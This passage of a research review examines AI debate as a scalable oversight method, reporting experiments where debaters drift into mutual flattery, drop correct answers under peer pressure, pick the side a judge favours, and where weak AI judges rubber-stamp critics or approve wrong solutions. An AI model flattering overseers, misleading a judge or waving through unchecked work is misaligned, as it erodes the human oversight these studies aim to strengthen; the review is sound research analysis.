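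Anthropic had already tried training debaters. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) lists refusal to argue for the incorrect answer among the problems the team wanted to rule out before training. Preliminary tests went broadly as the team had hoped. The team then rewarded versions of Claude 2 for convincing a judge of their assigned answer, and the models became more persuasive. However, each debater wrote only an opening statement and never saw its opponent's, so it had no chance to give in during an exchange.

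### Reports on newer models

Some researchers now plan for this problem. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), another version of the paper by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, includes a prompt that tells debaters to defend their assigned answer whether or not they think it is true, and warns that the whole experiment will be invalid if they do not argue as well as they can. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation the assumption that both debaters "will faithfully engage in an adversarial debate". These examples show that researchers know about the risk, but not how often newer models concede.

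Ko and Geiping (2026) report the most detailed observations of newer models in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 social and policy topics, with one model supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 and several from the Gemini and Qwen families. After each turn, the debaters filled in a questionnaire about their own position.

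Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions whichever side they had to argue. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. The topics had no correct answer, so the drift was not a refusal to defend a plain falsehood. It may not have been deference either, because models without an assigned side also settled on opinions of their own. Grok leaned towards support in those conversations too, so it may have stayed supportive because it agreed with its role rather than because it resisted its opponent.

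The transcripts look more like sycophancy. In a debate on school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite began by mildly appreciating each other's points and ended by exchanging compliments with hardly any argument. In a debate on banning mobile phones, Claude Haiku wrote that the two sides had moved from debating to solving the problem together. It asked whether they had properly tested their consensus, and Gemini praised the insight and agreed.

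Ko and Geiping had another model classify each turn. From GPT-4o mini's early turns to its late ones, rebuttals fell from 18% to 3%, concessions fell from 19% to 4%, and remarks that merely kept the conversation going rose from 2% to 51%. Its agreement score rose from 0.49 to 0.85. The model conceded less often because it had largely stopped disputing anything, so a count of open concessions would have missed much of its drift toward agreement. The experiment had no judge and no correct answers, so it cannot show how much such a drift would reduce accuracy.

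Researchers still worry that stronger models will abandon their assigned sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about science and technology. The researchers required each debater to argue consistently with a broader position because they were concerned that debaters trained to be truthful "might otherwise converge toward a shared position" by describing the same facts in different words.

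One debate was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The debater on the wrong side had to argue that the policy dealt only with exploratory research, while staying consistent with the broader falsehood that supersonic aircraft had never existed. It could not quietly accept that they had existed and argue only about the meaning of "research". The paper does not compare these debates with debates that lacked this requirement, so we do not know how often Claude Opus 4.5 would otherwise have abandoned its side.

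## Controlled experiments on how often debaters give up correct answers

Experiments on multi-agent debate can directly measure how often debaters give up their own answers, which is hard to infer from debaters who concede an assigned side. The debaters choose their own answers, so on questions with a known solution, researchers can count harmful flips (correct to wrong) and corrective flips (wrong to correct). Some of these experiments vary how agreeable the debaters are or what goal they pursue. Others add a control in which the models revise their answers without seeing any relevant peer response.

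### Debaters prompted to be more or less agreeable

Yao and colleagues ran debates with two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and 1,221 from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Two or three debaters answered separately, then revised their answers over five rounds. In some debates, a judge then read the arguments and picked one debater's answer.

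The paper uses three measures. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of debates that do not end in true consensus, among those that begin with disagreement and at least one correct debater. (Jiang and colleagues instead use "disagreement collapse" for debates that end without agreement.) The negative agreement rate is meant to show how often a debater abandons a correct answer during a disagreement, but the printed formula counts the rounds that begin with someone correct and end with nobody correct. For the sycophancy score, another model, GPT-5-mini, reads the debate and rates each debater from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo).

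Debates without a judge gave these results:

| Debaters | MMLU-Pro: best single model | MMLU-Pro: debate | MMLU-Pro: collapse rate | CommonsenseQA: best single model | CommonsenseQA: debate | CommonsenseQA: collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% | 55.3% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 80.4% |
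| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 43.4% |
| Three Llama | 62.9% | 65.2% | 36.6% | 85.0% | 84.5% | 49.4% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 27.5% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 43.3% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 66.5% | 70.4% | 33.3% | 85.5% | 84.9% | 51.6% |

With two debaters, 55–86% of disputes failed to reach true consensus. According to the paper's abstract, sycophancy makes debate less accurate than a single model. Five of the six two-debater results fit this claim, but with three debaters, all four groups beat the best single model on MMLU-Pro by 2.3 to 6.5 points and came within 0.6 points of it on CommonsenseQA.

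The collapse rate counts both debates that end in wrong consensus and debates in which the disagreement continues, so a high rate does not show that debaters gave up correct answers. A debate in which both debaters keep their answers for five rounds counts as a collapse, although neither has deferred to the other. Persistent disagreement may also explain part of the difference between pairs and trios, because a vote between two debaters who disagree has no majority.

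The collapse rate also applies only to disputes, in which one debater starts out right and the other wrong. On MMLU-Pro, pairs of the same model began in dispute and failed to reach true consensus on about 10% of all questions. With a collapse rate of 62%, this implies that only about 16% of questions began in dispute.

Adding a judge lowered the two-debater collapse rates to 36–46%. Part of this drop follows from the rules, since the judge must settle disputes that could otherwise stay open. A coin toss between the two original answers would give a rate of 50%.

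The main evidence for blaming sycophancy is a correlation of 0.902 between the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score across the set-ups tested on CommonsenseQA. Yao and colleagues infer that debaters who abandon correct answers usually do so through superficial agreement. However, they define sycophancy to GPT-5-mini partly as changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning, and ask it to look for signs of such changes. A debater that never changes its answer will score low on both measures, so some correlation is inevitable.

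The debaters also had to keep their explanations under 100 words, which left little room to show independent reasoning. The score may partly reflect polite wording, since debaters can voice agreement without changing their answers. More importantly, the comparison leaves out corrective flips, in which a debater abandons a wrong answer for the correct one. If debaters with high scores also make more of these, the score measures a general readiness to change answers.

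Yao and colleagues also varied agreeableness directly, with eight prompts. At level 1, the "troublemaker" puts accuracy first even if this means disagreeing. At level 8, the "peacemaker" tries to please the other debaters at the expense of the facts. They tested every combination of levels for two debaters, including debaters with no such prompt.

On CommonsenseQA, the prompts made little difference. Pairs of Qwen models scored between 81.98% and 83.87%, compared with 83.62% without persona prompts. Out of 1,221 questions, the best combination got three more right than the pair without persona prompts, and the worst, with two peacemakers, got 20 fewer. Pairs of one Qwen and one Llama model ranged from 78.95% to 82.06%. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for Qwen–Llama pairs on MMLU-Pro. These ranges probably exaggerate the effect, because the best and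 worst of dozens of combinations will differ partly by luck.

The paper advises mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. On CommonsenseQA, three-debater groups did best with a peacemaker and two troublemakers, but Qwen–Llama pairs did best with two troublemakers. The results support avoiding all-peacemaker groups more clearly than they support any particular mixture.

Surprisingly, two debaters lost little accuracy even when instructed to sacrifice it for harmony. They may have agreed on most questions from the start, or the prompt may have changed their tone more than their answers. Agreeable debaters may also have corrected more errors, which would offset some of the correct answers they gave up. The published accuracies are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Jiang and colleagues also gave debaters sycophancy prompts when they compared free debaters with debaters on fixed sides.

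*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) likewise found that such prompts had little effect. Four models proposed investment portfolios, then criticised and revised them over five rounds. A controller adjusted how agreeable the models were told to be, based on how similar their portfolios had become. But the models moved most towards agreement at the first revision, before the controller could adjust anything.

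The paper calls this sycophantic convergence, but sycophancy may not be the whole explanation. The models first proposed holding between 10% and 50% of their portfolios in cash, and ended with 55–61%. If they had simply deferred to a peer's proposal, they would have stayed within the original range. Repeated criticism may have made every model more cautious.

Yao and colleagues found that the judge's persona hardly mattered either. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed around 86–87% whether they prompted the judge to insist on correctness or to please the debaters. They see this as a sign that debates with a judge are robust to sycophancy. But the judge had to pick one of the debaters' answers, so it had no choice when they agreed and could not please both when they disagreed.

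### Rewarding correct answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied mixed-ability trios formed from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% alone on MMLU, the easier exam from which MMLU-Pro was developed. For each of three tests, the researchers ran two rounds of debate on 100 questions, repeated this with five random samples, and compared the majority vote before and after debate.

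On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. It lowered accuracy for seven groups on MMLU and for four on grade-school mathematics. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, while a group of one GPT-4o mini, one Llama and one Mistral rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, including a drop from 82.8% to 80.8% for a group of two GPT-4o mini models and one Mistral.

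Overall, debaters switched from correct to incorrect answers more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues see this as evidence of social influence, although a sensible debater might also doubt an answer that nobody else gave. The raw counts of switches also depend on how many correct answers a group starts with, but this objection does not apply to the falls in majority accuracy.

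Debate may have done so badly on CommonsenseQA partly because some of the test's questions have more than one reasonable answer. The example printed in the paper asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". On a question like this, a debater can switch from the official answer to another reasonable one and be marked as having made a harmful flip.

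Wynn and colleagues then tried to discourage sycophancy with an incentive borrowed from political science. Researchers in that field have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for correct ones. In the new prompt, each debater was told that it would receive a fixed payoff for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total. If debaters were knowingly giving up correct answers in order to agree, this incentive should have reduced the number of harmful flips.

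Debaters offered an imaginary payoff for being right did not give up correct answers less often, and in many cases they did so more often. One possible reason is that an imaginary payoff does not motivate a model the way money motivates a person. Another is that their peers had convinced them, in which case a stronger wish to be right would not help. Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone cannot explain the failures. But neither they nor Yao and colleagues asked the debaters to reconsider without seeing their peers' responses, so some may have changed their answers even without a debate.

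### Asking again without peers

Hao and colleagues addressed this problem with a no-peer control. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, their copies of GPT-4o changed 37% of their answers without seeing a peer's. Of the answers that did not change in this control, the copies switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when they saw only the answers. They gave up a correct answer in fewer than a third of these 960 switches, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316.

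Without the control, the influence of peers would have looked much larger. When copies saw their peers' answers, 2,436 answers changed, about two and a half times the 960 switches that Hao and colleagues attribute to peers. Of the 2,436, 55% also changed in the control, though not always to the same answer.

The 37% figure comes from disputed questions, about which the copies were probably unsure, so other researchers cannot subtract it from their own results as a general rate. The rate also varied by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Seeing its peers' answers lowered the Qwen3-Plus rate to 48%. Prompt wording also mattered in a separate test on graduate-level science questions, where 8.8% of answers changed when the prompt said to answer again and 16.7% when it said to reconsider.

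The 29.3% figure is uncertain for a different reason. Each copy went through the control only once, and a copy that kept its answer the first time might have changed it on a second attempt, so some apparent switches to a peer's answer may be chance. But the method also excludes every copy that changed its answer in the control, and some of those may have been open to influence from peers too.

Whether a copy switched depended heavily on how many of its four peers shared its answer. The next table covers copies that kept their answers in the control. For copies that started with a wrong answer, it includes only cases where at least one peer was correct.

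| Peers sharing the copy's answer | Correct copy adopts a wrong answer: answers only | Correct copy adopts a wrong answer: with reasoning | Wrong copy adopts the correct answer: answers only | Wrong copy adopts the correct answer: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

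To compare correct and wrong copies fairly, Hao and colleagues adjusted for these differences in support. When copies saw only their peers' answers, correct copies adopted a wrong answer 24% of the time and wrong copies adopted the correct answer 33% of the time. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the rates were 32% and 40%. Copies were therefore more likely to switch when they were wrong, which is the condition for useful agreement in the simple model of switching. But seeing the reasoning raised both rates by about the same amount, so it made copies more likely to switch but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

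Of the copies that kept a wrong answer in the control, 49% had no peer with the correct answer, and only 11% faced a correct majority.

Seeing peers' reasoning did improve individual accuracy on disputed questions, from 42.2% in the no-peer control to 45.9%. It did not improve the group's majority vote. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.22% of the time at first and 77.35% after reconsideration, both in the control and when copies saw their peers' reasoning. Compared with the control, reading the reasoning turned 107 majority answers from wrong to correct and another 107 from correct to wrong. It also used 57% more tokens.

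Another experiment tested how much an argument's content matters. A single peer supported a wrong answer with no explanation, with generic text that did not address the question, or with a plausible but mistaken argument.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o adopts the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A bare assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
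| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Text that merely resembled reasoning persuaded GPT-4o more often than a bare assertion did, but it persuaded DeepSeek less often. An argument about the question itself persuaded all three models most often. The high rates for GPT-4o do not represent ordinary debate, because Hao and colleagues chose cases in which it had seemed susceptible. In about half of those cases, the prompt also told the model that it had previously answered correctly when its answer had been wrong.

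On a broader set of questions, models gave up correct answers much less often. Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had answered correctly, and showed each model answers from four peers, three with the same wrong answer and one with the correct answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%. The copies of GPT-4o had originally agreed on at least two-thirds of these questions. The much higher rates in the experiment on disputed questions therefore reflect the difficulty of those questions as well as peer influence.

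### Irrelevant text in place of peers

*The Cost of Consensus*, another paper by Bertalanič and Fortuna, adds a second kind of control. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and revised twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and reasoning of its nine peers. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. A third condition tested whether extra text is disruptive regardless of its content, by giving each copy reasoning about unrelated problems.

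The researchers used GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, their own selection of difficult MMLU subjects. The percentages are the accuracy of the group's vote after the last round.

| Model and test | Debate | Irrelevant text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
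| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored lower than self-correction in every row, though the difference for Llama was not statistically significant on either test. According to the paper, debate also used 2.1–3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each copy had so much text to process. The samples were small (100 questions) in every row except the first, which had 1,017.

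The paper attributes much of this to sycophancy, but its controls cast doubt on that explanation. On GSM-Hard, copies of Qwen abandoned correct answers 6.9% of the time in the final round of debate, compared with 6.2% in self-correction and 7.1% when given irrelevant text. Reading their peers' responses therefore barely changed how often they gave up a correct answer in that round.

The same debates have a reported sycophancy rate of 73.4%, because the measure is much broader than its name suggests. The appendices define it as the share of all copies whose answer matches their peers' most common previous answer, whether or not they changed their own answer. A copy that starts with the right answer and keeps it counts as sycophantic if most of its peers are right too. The self-correcting copies had no contact with each other, and 73.0% of them also shared their group's most common answer.

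The measure gives even stranger results for models that rarely change their minds. Copies of Qwen2.5-32B had a sycophancy rate of 95.4% on GSM-Hard but abandoned none of their correct answers in the final round. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, reached 97.4% on MMLU-Hard in a round where it changed only 2.2% of its answers. The irrelevant-text control isn't a useful baseline either, because its sycophancy rate on MMLU-Hard was about 25%, roughly what chance would produce on questions with four options.

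Ministral had a more serious problem on GSM-Hard, where its copies abandoned correct answers 70% of the time in the final round and debate left the group 27.6 points below self-correction. But only 26.5% of copies matched their peers' most common answer, and they agreed with each other less than they did in self-correction, so they were losing correct answers without settling on a shared alternative. Much of the loss seems to have come from reading a lot of extra text, since irrelevant text alone accounted for 17 points of it.

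The effects of technical limits can also look like effects of debate. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard, the researchers limited each copy to 350 tokens. By the end of the debate, 82.2% of Ministral's outputs were cut off before giving an answer, and the group scored 26.3 points below self-correction. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap fell to 3.3 points.

The paper also reports an "oracle gap", the share of questions on which at least one copy had the correct answer but the group's vote was wrong. It treats a large gap as a sign that sycophancy makes groups discard correct answers. But on MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger in self-correction than in debate for all three models (41.7 points versus 24.3 for Llama). When ten copies work separately on a four-option question, at least one will often choose the correct answer, even if they are mostly guessing.

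Self-correction gave the models more space to reason than the prompt for the first answer, which allowed only four lines. This may explain much of the improvement after revision. On MMLU-Hard, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B that was given more space and told to check its work scored 66.7%, the same as ten self-correcting copies, while using about a tenth of the tokens.

Debate did better than self-correction in some of the paper's smaller tests. The reasoning model scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87% after self-correction. A mixed group of Llama and Ministral copies scored 62% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50% after self-correction. Each test had only about 100 questions, so these results are preliminary, but they count against a general rule that debate is worse than self-correction.

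### How much sycophancy remains

The two controlled studies seem to disagree about how peers affect debaters. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, peers clearly changed individual answers, but the group's vote was as accurate as in the control. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate made Qwen groups less accurate, yet the Qwen copies gave up correct answers about as often without peers in the final round as with them.

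Part of the conflict may come from when each study measured changes, and on which questions. Hao and colleagues looked at the first revision, on questions that were still in dispute. The Qwen figures cover all questions in the final round, when most debating copies already agreed. A copy with several supporters rarely gives way, while an isolated copy often does, so the average can match the control even if peers strongly affect both kinds of copy. Peers did increase agreement in the Qwen groups. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of copies shared the most common answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. The studies also used different models and numbers of rounds, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

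*Who Convinced Whom?* offers further evidence that debating with peers increases agreement but does little for accuracy. It compared three rounds of debate among three copies of a model with three rounds in which each copy reconsidered its answer alone. Debate was more accurate than the initial majority vote by 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than after separate reconsideration. In longer tests on questions on which the copies initially disagreed, 94–99% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds without contact.

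These controls show that peers cause debaters to change some answers, but not that debaters change them just to agree. A debater may instead treat its peers' answers as evidence. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested this by describing a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In all three models, the peer's record had more influence than its status. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

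If debaters agreed only for the sake of harmony, a peer's record should matter little to their answers. The models also gave a response more weight when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer, which simple deference doesn't easily explain. But a debater that treats its peers' answers as evidence can still go wrong if those peers are copies of the same model and share its mistakes. In another test by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o copies that started with a wrong answer ended up right 14% of the time when one of their four peers had the correct answer, 61% when two did and 89% when three did. They would presumably follow a mistaken majority in much the same way.

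Hao and colleagues also tried to stop copies from adopting their peers' answers without good reason. They used a new prompt to tell each copy to re-examine the question first, and to change its answer only if it could identify a specific fault in that answer. They tested the prompt on 294 copies, selected using the answer key, that had started with a correct answer and were at high risk of giving it up. Harmful flips fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose by 14.6 points.

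The benefit disappeared when the researchers did without the answer key and applied the prompt to the fifth of copies that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful flips fell by 1.4 percentage points, corrective flips by 2.1 and changes from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Their statistical model predicted fairly well which copies would adopt a peer's answer, but was much worse at predicting which would be harmed by it. The copies' own confidence helped little, since it averaged 99.5 out of 100 when their first answers were correct and 97.2 when they were wrong.

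## Experiments on judges who accept what debaters say

A test of an oversight debate can fail even when the debaters hold firm, because the judge may agree too readily. A judge may approve wrong answers that someone defends confidently. Debaters may also choose the side they expect the judge to favour, and then nobody challenges the judge's mistakes.

### Approval without a debate

AI judges often approve wrong answers even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback that AI systems had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time, slightly less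 often than a judge that approved everything.

A majority vote among the 14 judges estimated the share of valid comments more accurately than the worst single judge did, but it caught only 19.2% of the invalid ones because the judges shared a bias. When any four judges could veto a comment, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

Khan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that AI judges were too trusting. The debate transcripts marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the hidden story. The judges still gave credit to unverified quotations, despite warnings, until the researchers improved the prompt.

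Letting a judge gather its own evidence does not always solve the problem. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges inspected a database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also read a false preliminary assessment presented as expert opinion. It deferred to that assessment and gave the work a failing verdict. This judge was too harsh rather than too lenient, but it also trusted a claim over its own evidence.

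### Debates with freely chosen positions

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published a study in which debaters defended their own answers instead of assigned ones. GPT-5-mini debated before a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B debated before Qwen3-4B. The tasks were programming problems from a repaired version of BigCodeBench, which checks solutions with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require finding the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

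In some debates, two models each wrote a solution and then exchanged two rounds of speeches. In others, one model proposed a solution and a second model criticised it. The judge could also decide that both debaters were right or both were wrong. In the matching consultancies, models explained their own solutions without replying to anyone. In a further condition, the judge saw only the solutions.

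Verdicts were less accurate under debate than under consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. The arguments helped judges little in either procedure. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions were at least as accurate as those who also read the arguments, so the benefit came from seeing a stronger model's answer.

The largest failure came on the programming problems with two GPT-5-mini debaters. The judge endorsed 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were correct 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. These figures come from a minority of the debates, since both solutions were correct in 82% of rounds, but these are the cases where an overseer most needs to notice a mistake.

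Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a lively dispute led the judge to assume that one side must be right. That assumption is safe in most debate experiments, where researchers give one side the correct answer, but it was not safe here. An objection should lower the judge's confidence in a solution, but it also gives the debater a chance to reply. A judge that cannot check the reply may count it as a successful defence, making the solution seem better tested than one that nobody criticised.

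This explanation is probably incomplete. A judge that only assumed one debater was right would endorse one of the two solutions, so it would endorse half of the wrong solutions when both were wrong. The 90% rate suggests that the actual judge often endorsed both, and Elasky and Nakasako did find preliminary signs of a bias towards calling both debaters correct. Two different programs can both solve a problem, so the judge had no logical reason to choose between them. The researchers later abandoned debates with two proposers because each debater was rewarded only for its own solution and had no incentive to engage with the other. The judge may therefore have read two confident defences with little criticism of either.

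Better speeches reduced the problem on the puzzles. When GPT-5-mini debated with a single proposer, submitting the best of four versions of each speech raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1%. In consultancy, the same selection lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 75.0%, making this the only condition in which debate did better than consultancy.

### Faulty tests behind the 90% figure

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal attribute their most striking earlier result, the 90% figure, to faulty task descriptions and tests rather than to debate itself. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge endorsed them, so the test marked both debaters and the judge wrong.

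Such mistakes were common. Before the first study, the researchers found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 original tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208, and tried to repair them. A fuller review later found at least one problem in 646 tasks. Many of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have been correct verdicts, and in some debates it may have been rightly persuaded that a solution was valid.

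However, faulty tests cannot explain all of debate's poor results. With two proposers, debate was significantly less accurate than consultancy in six of eight comparisons. Only four of the eight comparisons used programming problems, so at least two of those six results were on ARC-AGI puzzles, where a solution either matches the correct grid or does not. The 90% figure should not be used to estimate how gullible judges are, but the study still gives some evidence that debate can mislead a weak judge.

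### Judges who follow a critic

In the later experiments, one model proposed a solution, a critic chose whether to agree with it, and a judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge on competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378.

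Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the pairs, though a simpler judge prompt halved one of these gains. The scores improved mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, debate made no clear difference. The critics in those pairs were no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so they could give it little help.

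In the transcripts, the judges in those two pairs also did less checking when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict as judge, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the reviewed consultancy transcripts but only 16–31% of the debate transcripts. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. The judges in the three successful pairs nearly always did some checking of their own.

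But even a judge that benefited from debate depended heavily on its critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared judges' recall, the share of cases they labelled correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall fell from 88% to 47% for Qwen3.5-35B, which debate helped on programming problems, and from 90% to 56% for gpt-oss-20B. Following the critic may not explain the whole drop, because critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, which would also trouble the judge. The researchers nevertheless describe much of the judges' behaviour as "rubber stamping", even though the prompts told judges to verify solutions and treat both sides critically.

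Most of the critics' errors came from approving wrong solutions, which left the judge with two stronger models agreeing on a mistake. This resembles the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, where the judge accepted nearly every consensus. A critic protects a judge from a wrong proposer only if the critic recognizes the mistake and disagrees.

Julian Michael, who has also run debate experiments, objected that this procedure is not adversarial and resembles a grader with extra help. He also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate because judges agree so often in consultancy. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairs, so the choice of measure does not explain the gains. His first objection still stands, because the experiments show that a weak judge can benefit from a capable and well-meaning critic, but oversight debate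 is supposed to work even when a debater wants to mislead the judge.

### Debaters who choose the judge's side

Yao and colleagues found that a judge's persona hardly affected accuracy. A judge's known opinions, however, can change what debaters decide to argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested this with questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views on 300 questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its view when the question was reworded.

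They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view. A model that had put duty before revenge, for example, faced a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. Each model could choose which side to defend.

All four models frequently abandoned their own view and took the side the judge was likely to favour, but they rarely changed sides when the prompt did not describe the judge. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often when they expected none.

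The paper calls this sycophancy, but a debater told to win has good reason to choose the side its judge already prefers. Either way, the danger for oversight is that the judge's prejudice goes unchallenged. In these debates, the judge still heard a challenge because the other model automatically received the opposite side. A lone consultant that picks the judge's side offers no such challenge, and neither would two debaters who were both free to pick that side.

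The experiment does not show whether siding with the judge's opinions helps a debater win. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, and its prompt told it to be objective, not to play the character described to the debaters. With this judge, all four models won more often when they defended their own views than when they argued against them. A judge that really held the described opinions might have favored models that argued against their own views.

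The results also do not establish that sincere debaters argue better. When Haiku judged the same question 24 times in debates between different models, it chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, so its own opinion probably mattered a great deal. If Haiku tended to share the debaters' views, they would win more often when defending those views, even if their arguments were no better. When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it generally rated those written against a model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

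Speaking order also influenced Haiku. When debaters took turns, Haiku significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six model pairings. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and always had the last word.

### People and AI judges with prior beliefs

A judge may reach the right verdict because it already knew the answer, or the wrong one because it kept a false belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* controlled for this by recording what judges believed beforehand. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

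Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain. A separate group's accuracy barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates, and that 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. Debate clearly helped them correct their beliefs, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

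The results for AI judges depended on the model and on where its beliefs came from. Some models answered from their own knowledge, while others received a prompt that assigned them a true or false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Judge | Own beliefs: before | Own beliefs: after | Assigned beliefs: before | Assigned beliefs: after |
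|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Three of these five models improved significantly in one condition or the other, so the paper's title is too sweeping. It fits the small open models better, since none of them improved significantly and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it started from its own beliefs.

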